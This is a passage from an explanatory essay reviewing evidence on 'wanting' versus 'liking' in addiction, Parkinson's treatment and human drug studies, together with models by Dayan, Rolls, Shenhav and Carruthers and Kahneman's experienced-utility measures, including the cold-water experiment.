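Setting also affects how much people enjoy a drug. Badiani, Caprioli and De Pirro (2019), in *Opposite environmental gating of the experienced utility ('liking') and decision utility ('wanting')*, reviewed experiments on this in rats and people. In one, rats gave themselves heroin and cocaine on alternate days. Some lived in the test chamber, while others entered an identical chamber only for the sessions. Rats make ultrasonic calls at around 50 kilohertz when they play, mate or get food, so the researchers used the number of these calls as a measure of pleasure. Rats that lived in the chamber called more after heroin than after cocaine, while the visiting rats called more after cocaine.

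The researchers then asked clients of a drug clinic in Rome, who had used both drugs for about 15 years on average, to recall how each had made them feel. The clients chose their answers from a diagram of pleasantness against energy. They remembered heroin as much more pleasant at home than outside, and cocaine as more pleasant outside than at home. These memories matched their preferences, since both rats and people tend to choose heroin at home and cocaine elsewhere.

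In this respect enjoyment and choice moved together, as the ordinary view of motivation would predict. The evidence for a separation is that people kept using drugs they remembered as unpleasant. In certain settings, almost two thirds recalled cocaine as mainly unpleasant. However, these are reports of remembered utility. A few minutes of intense pleasure followed by hours of anxiety could leave an unpleasant memory, and the user might still take the drug for the pleasure.

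Badiani and others also doubt that heroin depends on dopamine in the way cocaine does. Some of the evidence comes from positron emission tomography (PET), a scan that tracks a radioactive substance in the body. To detect dopamine release, researchers often use raclopride, which binds to the same receptors as dopamine, so less of it can bind when the brain releases dopamine. In one study, an injection of heroin gave addicted people a euphoric high without any detectable release of dopamine.

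This result supports Robinson and Berridge's view that dopamine is not what makes heroin pleasant, because it suggests that people can feel euphoria without a rise in dopamine. But if heroin doesn't release dopamine at all, it is hard to see how it could sensitize the dopamine system, as they claim.

Robinson and Berridge (2026) reply in *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?* that the people in that study were on methadone, a long-acting opioid, and were scanned only 24 hours after a dose, when tolerance could hide sensitization. In people who were not dependent, morphine reduced raclopride binding by 8 or 9 per cent. The scan is insensitive, so a reduction of 10 per cent may require about a fivefold rise in dopamine. Robinson and Berridge concede that no human study has found that heroin itself releases dopamine. They also accept that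 people prefer the two drugs in different places, but say this doesn't explain why only some users develop urges that outlast withdrawal. That is a fair reply, though there is still less human evidence for the theory for opioids than for stimulants.

### Parkinson's disease

Parkinson's disease destroys dopamine neurons, and its treatment raises dopamine activity again, so patients show the effects of both low and raised dopamine. Robinson and Berridge report that patients with low dopamine, whom doctors have often described as unable to feel pleasure, rate sugar and chocolate or vanilla milkshakes as highly as anyone else does, even when they are too apathetic to seek them out. Similarly, the dopamine-depleted rats still "liked" sugar.

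The treatments can have the opposite effect. Unmedicated patients are less likely than other people to misuse drugs or gamble compulsively. Up to 45 per cent of patients on dopamine agonists, which stimulate dopamine receptors directly, may develop strong new urges, for example to gamble, shop, binge on food or look at pornography. A smaller group craves another medicine, levodopa, which the brain turns into dopamine. These patients take far more than their doctors prescribe, and some visit several neurologists to get it. The craving can continue, and even grow, just after a dose, so it is hard to explain as a wish to escape withdrawal.

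*Compulsive drug use linked to sensitized ventral striatal dopamine transmission* (Evans, Pavese and colleagues, 2006) used raclopride scans to compare eight patients who took levodopa compulsively with eight who took it as prescribed. A dose of levodopa released more dopamine in the compulsive users' ventral striatum, the region that includes the nucleus accumbens. Compulsive users with greater dopamine release tended to report stronger "wanting" of the drug, but not greater "liking".

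A study of eight people can detect only a very strong correlation, so this one may have missed a real link with "liking". Nearly two decades later, *Behavioral Effects of Stimulated Dopamine Release and D2-like Receptor Displacement* (Aumann, Lee and colleagues, 2025) still listed the effect of a sudden release of dopamine on these patients' mood as unknown.

The wider pattern of new urges in Parkinson's patients is more persuasive than the scans. These patients take dopamine drugs to help them move, not for pleasure, so their urges can't have begun with a search for a high. Because doctors prescribe the treatment and can adjust it, *Parkinson's disease under dopamine replacement therapy as a human framework* recommends studying these patients to learn how addiction works. The new urges strongly suggest that extra dopamine activity can create motivation in people. They don't show whether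 patients enjoy gambling or shopping more than before, which would require carefully measuring their enjoyment during the activity.

### Blocking dopamine and opioids in healthy volunteers

Patients differ from other people in many ways besides their dopamine. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* reviews the human drug studies among other evidence. It suggests that wanting and liking usually separate only when a drug or disease interferes with dopamine. It reports that lowering dopamine activity reduced how much people said they wanted more food, cocaine or heroin, but did not change their liking ratings.

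Individual studies support the separation less clearly. In *Dopamine and food reward*, Hardman, Herbert and colleagues (2012) gave 17 men a drink lacking tyrosine and phenylalanine, the amino acids the body uses to make dopamine, and on another day a balanced drink. Five hours after the depleting drink, when its effect peaked, the men liked food as much as before. They were also willing to pay as much for it, although low dopamine should have reduced their motivation. The only reported difference was that they felt less hungry after a set meal. The study therefore supports the claim that taste pleasure survives a fall in dopamine, but only weakly supports the claim that wanting declines. The drink may also have lowered dopamine too little to affect either.

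Korb, Götzendorfer and colleagues (2020), in *Dopaminergic and opioidergic regulation during anticipation and consumption*, came much closer to the animal experiments. They gave 131 healthy volunteers one of three pills: amisulpride, which blocks certain dopamine receptors; naltrexone, which blocks opioid receptors; or a placebo. The rewards were sips of sweet milk with more or less chocolate flavour, and gentle strokes on the forearm at different speeds. In each round, the volunteers learned which reward was on offer and rated how much they wanted it. They then squeezed a hand grip, and squeezing harder made them more likely to get that reward instead of a less pleasant one. Finally, they received a reward and rated how much they liked it.

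Electrodes on the face recorded small movements in two muscles, one that draws the eyebrows together in a frown and one that pulls up the corners of the mouth in a smile. These recordings took the place of the tongue protrusions and gapes used in rat studies.

| Measure | Dopamine blocker | Opioid blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Rated wanting | No change | No change |
| Effort for milk | Lower | Lower |
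| Effort for touch | No clear change | No clear change |
| Frowning before milk | More | More |
| Rated liking | No change | No change |
| Smiling more at better-liked rewards | No clear change from placebo | Pattern reversed, but the result was uncertain |

For milk, the average squeeze was about 80 on the study's scale with placebo, 75 with the dopamine blocker and 74 with the opioid blocker. Both drugs should reduce effort if dopamine and opioids both contribute to "wanting", as they do in rats. The volunteers worked less for the milk even though they said they wanted it just as much.

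The smiles are the only sign in the study that the two drugs affect pleasure differently. On placebo, people smiled more at rewards they liked more, and on the opioid blocker naltrexone they smiled less at those rewards. After correction for the number of tests, this result missed the usual 0.05 threshold for significance (p = 0.09), although a Bayesian analysis supported the difference between naltrexone and placebo.

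The comparison between the two drugs matters more, because if opioids affect pleasure and dopamine doesn't, the opioid blocker should change smiling more than the dopamine blocker does. Those two groups did not differ reliably, and the dopamine blocker group's smiles hardly increased with liking either. Korb and colleagues also note that the dose of amisulpride, the dopamine blocker, was at the low end of the range that blocks dopamine, and that smaller doses can increase dopamine signalling. Their experiment gives reasonable evidence that both drugs reduce effort for food, but only weak evidence that opioids matter more than dopamine for pleasure.

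Other studies haven't strengthened that hint. In *Opioid antagonism modulates wanting-related frontostriatal connectivity*, 116 volunteers rated how much they wanted and liked everyday items such as candles and batteries, and the opioid blocker did lower their ratings of wanting. In *Opioid-blunted cortisol response to stress is associated with increased negative mood*, volunteers took morphine, which stimulates opioid receptors, and squeezed a grip to earn pleasant touch while electrodes recorded the activity of two facial muscles. Morphine had no significant effect on their effort or on the activity of either muscle.

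### Does dopamine make music more enjoyable?

An experiment with music gave a result the theory doesn't predict. Ferreri and colleagues (2019) gave volunteers levodopa, which raises dopamine, and risperidone, which blocks it, and compared each with a placebo. Levodopa increased both the pleasure the volunteers took in music and their motivation to get it, and risperidone reduced both. The review *Ventral tegmental area dopaminergic action in music therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder* concludes that dopamine has a causal role in musical pleasure.

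A defender of the theory could reply that anticipation is a large part of enjoying music, because waiting for the chorus or for a chord to resolve is exciting. The same review describes scans that showed more dopamine release in the caudate, part of the upper striatum, while people looked forward to the music, and more in the nucleus accumbens while they listened. If levodopa made the anticipation more intense, people might report more pleasure from the whole song even if each passage sounded no better.

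This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test. Almost any pleasure that lasts more than a few seconds includes some anticipation, so the same reply could explain away almost any finding that dopamine increases pleasure. The simplest reading of Ferreri and colleagues' result is that dopamine contributes to some human pleasures. The evidence that dopamine doesn't affect pleasure comes mainly from studies of taste, and music may be different.

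### What does a rating of wanting measure?

Many of these results depend on asking people how much they want something. *Guidelines for assessment of affect-related constructs* gives a typical question: "How much do you want to eat this item right now?" Most people shown a picture of a chocolate bar would probably answer from their memory of how chocolate tastes. Their answer would then reflect predicted utility and might miss the urge that a cue triggers.

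In a 2011 paper on food, *You Say It's Liking, I Say It's Wanting*, the psychologist Remco Havermans argued that measures meant to separate wanting from liking in people often fail to do so. For example, when people are asked how much they like a food in a photograph and how much they want it, they haven't tasted it yet, so both answers may draw on the same expectation.

In *Measuring wanting and liking from animals to humans*, Pool and colleagues (2016) reviewed the methods of the human studies. Most studies defined the two terms in line with the animal research, but many measured wanting in much the same way as others measured liking. Pool and colleagues identified expected pleasantness as a major source of the confusion and a likely reason for the contradictory results.

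The objection weakens some findings more than others. If both ratings express the same expectation, they should rise and fall together, so a study that finds no separation may have asked one question twice. The objection explains the ten-year study of drinkers less well, because their wanting rose while their liking stayed level. Something other than expected pleasure must have raised their wanting ratings, possibly a need for relief and not only "wanting".

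Researchers have tried to avoid relying on self-report by using quick computer sorting tasks. The best known is the Implicit Association Test, in which people press keys to sort words or pictures, and faster responses to some pairings than to others supposedly reveal their attitudes. Meissner, Grigutsch and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures*, report that its scores predict behaviour poorly, with average correlations of 0.27 in one large analysis and 0.14 in another. They suggest this may be because the test usually measures how favourably people regard a thing, while their behaviour depends more on how much they want it. They recommend tests designed to measure wanting, but researchers still need to show that such tests predict behaviour better.

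### Human tasks that resemble the animal tests

Cue-triggered effort is probably the best human measure of "wanting". People learn that an action, such as squeezing a grip, earns a reward. Separately, they learn that a picture comes before the same reward whatever they do. The experimenter then shows the picture and measures whether they squeeze harder, so nobody has to rate anything. This is close to the experiment in which a light made rats on amphetamine press the sugar lever. *"Wanting" versus "needing" related value* (Bosulu, Allaire and colleagues, 2022) cites related findings with rewards other than the usual points and money, in which cues for M&Ms, or pictures of cigarettes for smokers, lead people to consume more even after they have had their fill.

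Rats also approach and nibble the cue itself, as they did with the salt lever. Researchers call this sign-tracking. Heck, Durieux and colleagues (2025), in *Implementations of sign- and goal-tracking behavior in humans*, found 48 studies that looked for something similar in people. Adults rarely walk up to a lever and handle it, perhaps because they have learned not to touch what isn't theirs, so most researchers measure their eye movements or reaction times instead. Someone counts as a sign-tracker if they keep looking at the cue rather than where the reward will appear. Heck and colleagues conclude that sign-tracking probably exists in people, but that the methods vary widely and need validation. Looking at a cue for a long time is also much weaker evidence of "wanting" than gnawing on it.

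The nearest human equivalent to the rat measure of "liking" is a recording of the person's face while they taste or feel the reward. Even this is less direct, since adults can smile out of politeness or suppress a smile.

Stussi and Pool (2022), in *Multicomponential affective processes modulating food-seeking behaviors*, describe a brain-imaging study that measured both cue-triggered effort and pleasure from food. The effort involved a part of the ventral striatum resembling the core of the rat's nucleus accumbens. Pleasure involved an area of the frontal cortex and a part of the ventral striatum resembling the shell of the nucleus accumbens, where rats have a hedonic hotspot. The match with rats is encouraging, but we can't tell from a scan alone whether either part of the striatum produces the effort or the pleasure.

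There is good evidence that wanting can grow in people without a matching growth in liking. Addiction and the effects of Parkinson's drugs both suggest this, and it is hard to explain otherwise why the drug users worked for doses they couldn't feel. There is moderate evidence that people with too little dopamine still enjoy tastes. The evidence that opioids produce pleasure in people while dopamine does not is much weaker, and the music experiment counts against the claim about dopamine.

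The human evidence is weak partly because the tools are imprecise. Experimenters can inject an opioid into a single hotspot in a rat's brain, whereas a naltrexone pill blocks opioid receptors throughout a person's brain, including many that affect effort, hunger or mood. Small and inconsistent effects on human pleasure are therefore about what we would expect even if people have the same hotspots.

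## Why would a brain have both, and are they really two things?

One simple answer is that pleasure helps an animal learn what is good, while desire drives it to act. *Wanting vs. Liking Revisited*, an internet forum post, suggests that "liking" is how positive reinforcement feels from the inside. *Report on Candidate Computational Indicators for Conscious Valenced Experience* (2024) finds a similar idea in work by the philosopher Richard Holton and Berridge, in which "liking" is a critic that estimates how good things are and "wanting" is an actor that adjusts behaviour to match. But healthy animals sometimes learn to prefer a food for reasons unrelated to its taste, whereas an animal that learned only from pleasure would, with enough experience, pursue whatever it enjoyed most. The computational neuroscientist Peter Dayan's explanation is that pleasure is only a first estimate of what a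 thing is worth.

### Taste as an early estimate

Food is worth eating mainly because it nourishes, but the nourishment comes well after the meal. By the time a rat has digested a berry, it has done dozens of other things, and its brain has to connect the benefit with the berry. Computer scientists call this the temporal credit assignment problem. Dayan (2022), in *"Liking" as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value*, proposes that taste helps to solve it. Sweet things usually contain energy, so the brain can use sweetness to estimate a food's worth within a second of the first bite, then correct the estimate later using signals from the gut.

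Dayan builds this idea on the dopamine prediction error, leaving out the discount factor γ:

δ = r + V(next) − V(now).

After each moment, the animal adds α × δ to V(now), where α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. If r stands for nutrition, it is zero until digestion, so the first meal changes only the value of the last moment before digestion. Each later meal also changes the value of one moment further back.

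In Dayan's first simulation, an animal starts each trial in a place where it has a 30 per cent chance of finding food. Digestion comes about ten steps later and is worth 1, so the place is worth 0.3 on average. With a learning rate of 0.1, the animal learns this very slowly. A higher rate would speed up learning, but the animal's estimate would swing with each lucky or unlucky trial.

### A hint that cancels out

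Programmers often speed up learning by adding extra rewards along the way, a technique called shaping. But the learner may pursue the extra rewards for their own sake. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a football-playing program that earns a bonus for touching the ball. It may learn to touch the ball, back off and touch it again, without trying to win.

Ng, Harada and Russell found a safe way to do it in 1999. They gave each state a number, φ (phi), which is high where long-run reward seems likely, and rewarded the learner only for changes in φ. The error becomes

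δ = r + [φ(next) − φ(now)] + V(next) − V(now).

The football player now gains φ by approaching the ball and loses the same amount by backing off, so going back and forth earns nothing. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* proves that a bonus of this form leaves the best behaviour unchanged. It also proves that no other kind of bonus is guaranteed to do so without further knowledge of the task.

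φ is zero before the first bite, jumps when the animal tastes something sweet, stays up while the food is in the gut and drops back to zero once digestion is complete, so the rise and the fall cancel. Dayan identifies "liking" with the change in φ, which for food means the jump at the first taste. When he added a perfectly accurate φ to the simulation, the value of the starting place began to climb the first time the animal found food there.

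A less accurate hint still helps, but it disrupts learning along the way. Dayan tried a φ that faded steadily after the first taste. The value of the starting place rose quickly, then sank a little between about the 200th and 400th trials because each small fall in φ counted as a disappointment, and later recovered.

Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, gives another way to see why the hint does no lasting harm. He proves that a learner with this kind of shaping behaves exactly like an unshaped learner that starts out believing each state is worth φ. Experience gradually overwrites that belief, but it can matter a great deal in the meantime, because a learner that starts out too pessimistic may take an extremely long time to find its goal. By the same logic, an animal that tries a nourishing food and finds it foul may never eat it again.

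### Three flavours

Dayan then imagines three flavours. One isn't sweet but is very nutritious (φ = 0, r = 2), one is very sweet but has no nutritional value (φ = 2, r = 0), and one is middling in both (φ = 1, r = 1).

A simplified version with only two steps shows what happens. Suppose each flavour comes from its own coloured spout, and digestion follows the taste directly. The two errors are

- on tasting: δ = φ + V(taste) − V(spout)
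- on digesting: δ = r − φ − V(taste)

Learning stops when both errors are zero. The second equation then gives V(taste) = r − φ, and substituting this into the first gives V(spout) = φ + (r − φ) = r. The sweetness term φ cancels, so the spout's learned value equals the food's value to the body.

With Dayan's learning rate of 0.4, the value of each spout changes like this:

| Flavour | After 1 taste | After 3 | After 5 | After 10 | In the end |
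|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not sweet, nutritious | 0 | 0.70 | 1.33 | 1.91 | 2 |
| Sweet, empty | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Middling in both | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 1 |

At first the animal prefers the sweet, empty flavour. By the fourth taste its order of preference has completely reversed. Its "liking" hasn't changed, because φ is fixed and the empty flavour tastes as sweet as ever. The animal ends up seeking the flavour it "likes" least and ignoring the one it "likes" most. The middling flavour needs no correction, since its taste was an accurate guide from the start.

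As far as Dayan knew, nobody had run this exact experiment, but several come close. *Learning of food preferences* describes mice that could drink either glucose or a calorie-free sweetener for 48 hours. They drank similar amounts of each at first but strongly preferred glucose by the end. *Gut–brain circuits for fat preference* mentions mice that lack sweet taste receptors and still come to prefer sugar, which is their equivalent of the flavour that nourishes without being sweet.

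The two influences also run through different nerves. According to *Sweet Taste Is Complex*, silencing certain neurons that carry signals from the gut stops mice from developing a preference for sugar over sweetener, but doesn't change their attraction to sweetness. This supports Dayan's separation of an early estimate from a later correction, but it doesn't confirm that the value of an empty sweetener falls to zero. Testing that would require comparing the sweetener with plain water after long experience. The evidence is mostly from rodents, and *Do Nonnutritive Sweeteners Alter Appetite and Food Preferences in Children?* warns that it doesn't establish that the same mechanisms determine what children choose to eat.

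### When is it right to pursue something without "liking" it?

Dayan concludes that when taste and nutrition conflict, nutrition should take priority. An animal that works for a food it doesn't "like" may therefore not be mistaken, because it has learned something about the food that it can't taste. He compares "liking" to a loan that the processes behind "wanting" must repay in good time.

Sensitized "wanting" in addiction can look the same from the outside, but no long-run benefit justifies the pursuit. In the model's terms, a drug that raises dopamine directly could imitate the late signal of a food's worth, so the animal learns to place a high value on something that doesn't benefit its body. Sensitization could then make the animal "want" the drug even more than that false value would justify. To judge whether strong pursuit with weak "liking" is a mistake, we therefore also have to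 know what the thing does for the animal later.

The later signal can be wrong too. A chemical relative of glucose called MDG activates sugar sensors in the gut, although the body can't use it as fuel. Mice still come to prefer it to a calorie-free sweetener, but *Sugar Metabolism Regulates Flavor Preferences and Portal Glucose Sensing* found that they much prefer flavours paired with real glucose. Fructose causes the opposite error, because it provides energy but apparently produces little of the gut signal that drives "wanting". Dayan allows for such errors in a broader version of his theory, in which evolution has given animals two estimates of worth, one from the senses and one from inside the body that is better informed but still fallible.

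"Worth" here also means benefit to the body. A person's enjoyment of a diet drink is real even though the drink lacks calories. Dayan's theory explains what "liking" does for learning, not how much a pleasant moment counts in someone's life.

The theory fits several results from the animal experiments. If an opioid in a hedonic hotspot raises φ, it should increase both "liking" and eating, and experiments show that it does. A sweet taste should also excite dopamine neurons whether or not calories follow. Dayan cites a study by Tellez and colleagues in which sugar and the sweetener sucralose released the same amount of dopamine in the ventral striatum.

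The salt lever is harder to explain because Dayan treats "wanting" as a learned value, so his basic model has the same difficulty as other prediction-error accounts. The shock rod is harder still, since it had neither an attractive first estimate nor any later benefit. Dayan's model gives a good reason for a brain to have two signals, but it doesn't cover everything Berridge means by "wanting".

### Rolls: one goal, before and after

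Edmund Rolls thinks that a single specification of a goal makes an animal want the goal before reaching it and like it afterwards. In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, he argues that it is more efficient for genes to specify perhaps 100 goals, such as sweet tastes and pleasant touch, and let the animal learn whatever actions achieve them. Specifying a fixed response to each stimulus, as when a chick pecks at grain, would take a great many instructions and leave the animal inflexible.

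Rolls gives the example of an even chance of getting fruit juice worth 1. Before the outcome, the motivational value is 0.5. Afterwards, the emotional value is 1 if the juice arrives and 0 if it doesn't. Wanting and liking have different values here only because the animal has learned the outcome in between.

Rolls's best evidence comes from meals. People who have eaten one food until they are full rate its pleasantness at about zero and stop eating it. If the experimenter then unexpectedly offers a different food, they find it pleasant and eat more. Rolls and his colleagues also found neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex of monkeys, a region behind the eyes, that respond to the taste or sight of food only while the monkey is hungry. Hunger seems to change how rewarding the food is, and both eating and enjoyment follow from that. This idea also fits the salt experiment quite well, since Rolls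 lists salt as a reward only for an animal that is short of it.

Rolls also criticises the evidence on the other side. He doubts that the facial reactions reveal how much an animal values its food, because animals still make them when only the brainstem is left to control behaviour. He adds that an overtrained animal may keep responding for food out of habit even when it is full, which can look like "wanting" without "liking".

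His point about habit is a useful warning for any experiment with long training, but habit can't explain the salt lever result, because those rats had a habit of avoiding the lever. His point about the brainstem is weaker, because the forebrain can change those reactions in an intact rat.

Rolls attributes most separations between wanting and liking to interference with dopamine, but the two also separate when healthy animals learn about flavours. If one specification produced both, an animal that learned that a flavour was nourishing should come to enjoy it about as much as it sought it. Dayan reports that researchers once expected this, but found that the flavour becomes only slightly more pleasant, while the animal's "wanting" for it grows much more.

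### Shenhav: feeling as the only motive

In *The affective gradient hypothesis*, the psychologist Amitai Shenhav gives feeling an even larger role. Most theories of decision-making assume that the brain calculates a value for each option, and that feelings influence the calculation or result from it. Shenhav proposes that the only kind of value that drives action is affect, by which he means any feeling that is good or bad to some degree, including mild and fleeting ones.

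On this view, people constantly imagine situations they could end up in and how each would feel, and they act to reach the ones that would feel better. The more vivid or likely a situation seems, the more its feeling affects what they do. Someone writing a grant application might think of winning the grant, missing the deadline, eating lunch and reading a new email. She keeps writing while the thought of missing the deadline is the most vivid, and opens the email when a notification makes the thought of reading it more vivid.

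The hypothesis explains why people choose one goal over another, while many theories describe only how people pursue a goal once they have it. It also explains why a cue can cause a relapse, since a reminder of the drug makes the high easier to imagine. According to Shenhav, people may take a drug because they expect to enjoy it, because they expect to feel bad if they don't satisfy the craving, or because the long-term risks don't feel bad enough. Drug use without enjoyment is therefore consistent with the hypothesis, which holds that expected feelings drive action. In Kahneman's terms, people choose by predicted utility, and their predictions can be wrong.

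The hypothesis has more trouble explaining cases where a person or animal pursues something without expecting any feeling from it, such as the cocaine users who mistook their dose for placebo and the rats that returned to the shock rod. Shenhav could suggest that they expected relief from some tension nobody measured. But if an unmeasured feeling can always be proposed as the explanation, no behaviour could count against the hypothesis.

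Shenhav suggests testing the hypothesis by listing the outcomes a person has in mind and measuring how likely each seems and how it would feel. If a cue strengthened someone's urge without changing any of these, that would count against the hypothesis. He leaves open how much motivated behaviour could continue without affect.

### Carruthers: desire with pleasure built in

In *Pleasure and Desire*, which summarises part of his 2025 book *Explaining our Actions*, the philosopher Peter Carruthers argues that pleasure is part of what a desire is, because to desire something is to represent it as pleasant. This reverses the account many philosophers give, in which pleasure is an experience that someone wants to have or to continue. Carruthers objects that people enjoy finishing a tedious job without wanting the finishing to go on, or wanting another such job. On his view, when someone considers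 an option, they imagine it, the brain's valuation networks respond with some pleasure or displeasure, and this response becomes part of how they represent the option. He also holds that pleasure represents benefit to the organism, so a desire can be mistaken much as a belief can.

This is close to Dayan's idea that "liking" is an estimate of worth, but Carruthers uses the word "pleasure" more broadly. He counts the brain's response to sugar and fat in the gut as unconscious pleasure. On his view, a mouse that learns to seek a nutritious flavour that isn't sweet is still guided by pleasure, though not the pleasure of taste. Experiments can show that signals from the tongue and the gut differ, but not whether both should be called pleasure, so much of the disagreement with Dayan is about words.

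The disagreement about sudden urges is more substantial. Carruthers thinks that desires also contain an automatic urge to move, which leads to action unless the person holds it back. In his view, the urge affects decisions only indirectly, because holding it back can be unpleasant. This explains well why someone reaches for a biscuit while meaning not to. It is less convincing for an addicted person who spends the whole day planning how to get a drug, because such planning involves many decisions.

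Carruthers described this problem himself in *Liking versus Wanting*, a draft he gave up after a reviewer pointed out that it overlapped with the work of Holton and Berridge. His everyday example is playing solitaire during breaks from writing. He often starts another game after deciding to stop, though he is bored and doesn't expect to enjoy even winning. He doubts that habit fully explains addiction. People can usually interrupt a habit without much distress, and someone who can't inject a drug will gladly snort it, even though that takes different movements.

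He also cites rats that had learned to pull a chain for food. After experimenters gave them a drug to make the food disgust them, the rats kept pulling the chain until they tasted the food again. If they had decided by imagining the food and responding to the thought of it, they should have stopped at once.

The draft concludes that a cue can create a goal directly, without any expectation of pleasure, and that the person then uses ordinary planning to reach it. This explains the addicted person's busy day better than an urge to move does. It is also close to Berridge's distinction, because it means people can pursue things without enjoying them or expecting to.

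## How is experienced utility measured, and how do choices depart from it?

To find out whether someone chose the less enjoyable of two things, a researcher has to measure enjoyment separately from the choice. With rats, researchers can judge enjoyment of a taste from facial expressions. People can also say how they feel, and Kahneman preferred to ask them during the experience.

### Measuring a moment or a day

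In a moment-by-moment report, a person repeatedly signals how good or bad they feel, which produces a curve of instant utility. Film viewers have done this with a sliding knob that controlled a row of coloured lights, and colonoscopy patients have rated their pain every 60 seconds. Kahneman and colleagues report that people who gave no running ratings judged the episodes much the same way afterwards, which suggests that attending to a feeling doesn't much change how people remember it.

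An observer can sometimes do the rating instead. For 53 of the colonoscopy patients, an observer estimated their discomfort every minute during the procedure. The worst and last of these estimates predicted the patients' later judgements (a correlation of 0.71, where 1 would be perfect) about as well as self-ratings did for other patients (0.67). Pain may be easier to rate this way than other feelings because it is hard to hide.

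Weighing pleasures against pains also requires a zero point. Kahneman and colleagues compare it to the feeling of being neither hot nor cold. Someone who puts each hand in a pail of warm water, one warmer than the other, will eventually report this neutral feeling in both hands. The feeling is the same even though the temperatures differ.

Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, doubts that the zero point stays the same when people's lives change. A woman who becomes rich enough to eat caviar may get less pleasure from tuna than she used to, in which case a lower rating is correct. But she may instead enjoy tuna as much as ever and rate it lower because she judges more strictly. We can't tell from her ratings alone which has happened.

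People can't keep adjusting a sliding knob all day, so researchers use experience sampling for longer periods. A pre-programmed beeper goes off from time to time, and the person records what they are feeling at that moment. Because the person doesn't choose the moments, the record includes dull ones as well as memorable ones.

The day reconstruction method is less intrusive. People divide the previous day into episodes, such as the journey to work or lunch with a friend, and report how long each one lasted and how they felt during it. A researcher can then weight each feeling by its duration. Kahneman and Sugden (2005), in *Experienced utility as a standard of policy evaluation*, considered using the method to judge public policies instead of asking people what they would choose or pay, partly because people often mispredict what they will enjoy. The method still relies on memory, though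 only of the previous day, so answers will be inaccurate if people judge a two-hour meeting by its last five minutes.

### From moments to a total

Kahneman and colleagues derive their adding-up rule from three main axioms:

- Adding a neutral period, neither pleasant nor unpleasant, leaves an episode's total utility unchanged.
- Making a moment better never lowers the total.
- Replacing one part of an episode with a part of higher total utility makes the whole better, whatever comes before or after it. This is separability.

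Together with a technical condition that rules out sudden jumps, the axioms imply that episodes rank in the order of

total utility = ∫ v(u(t)) dt,

where u(t) is instant utility at time t, and v is a scaling function that never decreases and gives 0 for a neutral moment.

To see why, suppose we cut an episode into equal slices of time. Separability means that each slice contributes independently of its neighbours, and a theorem by the economist W. M. Gorman then lets us write the total as a sum. The first axiom means that a pleasant slice followed by neutral ones is worth as much as the same slice preceded by them, so a slice contributes the same amount wherever it falls. As the slices get thinner, the sum becomes an integral, the area under Edgeworth's curve.

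The function v is needed because a pain rated 6 may not be twice as bad as a pain rated 3. Comparing durations can show how much worse it is. In Mitrouchev's example, an observer judges that one minute at −5 is as bad as two minutes at −3, so −5 must count for twice as much as −3. The sum for Ana's party left out v by assuming that her ratings were already on an even scale. Kahneman and colleagues state that assumption as a further axiom, which makes the total the integral of instant utility.

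It follows that the order of the moments makes no difference, which seems wrong at first. Mitrouchev objects with the case of John, who plays football and then has a beer. He rates the game 6 and the beer 7, for a total of 13. If he drinks the beer first, he rates it only 5, and the game falls to −3 because he has to run with a full stomach, for a total of 2.

The order of events clearly matters to John. This is consistent with the axiom, which applies to his feelings after the order of events has already affected them. Someone who knew only that he had spent an hour at 6 and an hour at 7 would have no reason to ask which came first.

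John's case makes it hard to value the beer alone, since drinking it first also spoils the game. Mitrouchev suggests treating episodes as separate only when enough time lies between them. Read goes further in *Back to Kahneman*, arguing that we can call one episode better for a person than another only if we know that the choice between them would leave the rest of the person's life unchanged. He can't think of any episode that meets this condition. He also doubts that a single scale captures everything people feel. Colonoscopy patients who rated their pain may have felt fear, hope or even curiosity as well. He provisionally concludes that there may be few cases, short of an entire life, in which we can confidently use total utility as the standard.

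That seems too strict when the side effects are small, or when they favour the same option as the episode itself. But Read's objection is serious when an episode affects important later decisions, as a medical examination can.

The integral also gives every minute the same weight, whenever it occurs. Economists usually accept that a person may care less about the distant future. Kahneman and colleagues reply that the future seems less important only to someone choosing now, and that the total enjoyment in an episode doesn't depend on when someone assesses it. They add that discounting favours actions, including many self-destructive habits, that bring immediate benefits and long-term harm.

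Mitrouchev's counterexample is a man who feels −2 when he gets up for work and 7 when he plays with his cat in the evening. He gives the evening extra weight because he cares about it more. But the 7 already reflects how much he enjoys the evening, so extra weight would count the enjoyment twice. If he values the cat's company for some reason besides enjoyment, he is using a different standard, and Kahneman and colleagues allow for other standards.

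### The cold-water experiment

The first two axioms imply that adding pain to an episode can't improve it. Adding a neutral half-minute leaves the episode's total utility unchanged, and making that half-minute painful can't raise it. People's choices often violate this principle, even though it seems obvious.

Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, paid 32 male students to put a hand in cold water. In the short trial, each student kept one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, he did the same with the other hand, then kept it there for another 30 seconds while the experimenter secretly warmed the water to about 15°C, which most students found less painful but still unpleasant. Half the students had the long trial first. Each student rated his pain from 0 to 14 by turning a control. Later, the experimenter told each student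 that he would have to repeat one of the two trials and asked him to choose which.

Twenty-two of the 32 (69 per cent) chose the long trial. In a replication without the pain scale, 24 of 37 (65 per cent) did so.

Kahneman's explanation has two parts. The peak-end rule holds that remembered utility is close to the average of an episode's most intense moment and its last one. Duration neglect means that the length of the episode has little or no effect on the judgement. For 21 of the students, pain fell by at least two points as the water warmed, on average from 8.5 at 60 seconds to 4.4 at 90 seconds. Their figures give the following comparison:

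| | Short trial | Long trial |
|---|---|---|
| Worst pain | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Pain at the end | 8.5 | 4.4 |
| Peak-end average | 8.5 | 6.45 |
| Total pain (points × seconds) | 510 | 703.5 |

The totals assume that pain stayed at 8.5 throughout the first minute and then fell in a straight line. Pain probably builds up as a hand gets colder, but the first minute was the same in both trials, so this simplification can't affect which total is larger. The long trial adds about 193 points of pain but has a lower peak-end average.

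A student who remembered both trials accurately and wanted as little pain as possible would never choose the long one. But 69 per cent isn't very far above the 50 per cent we would expect if students couldn't tell the trials apart. It is more convincing that 17 of the 21 students whose pain clearly fell chose the long trial, compared with only five of the 11 who felt little or no improvement.

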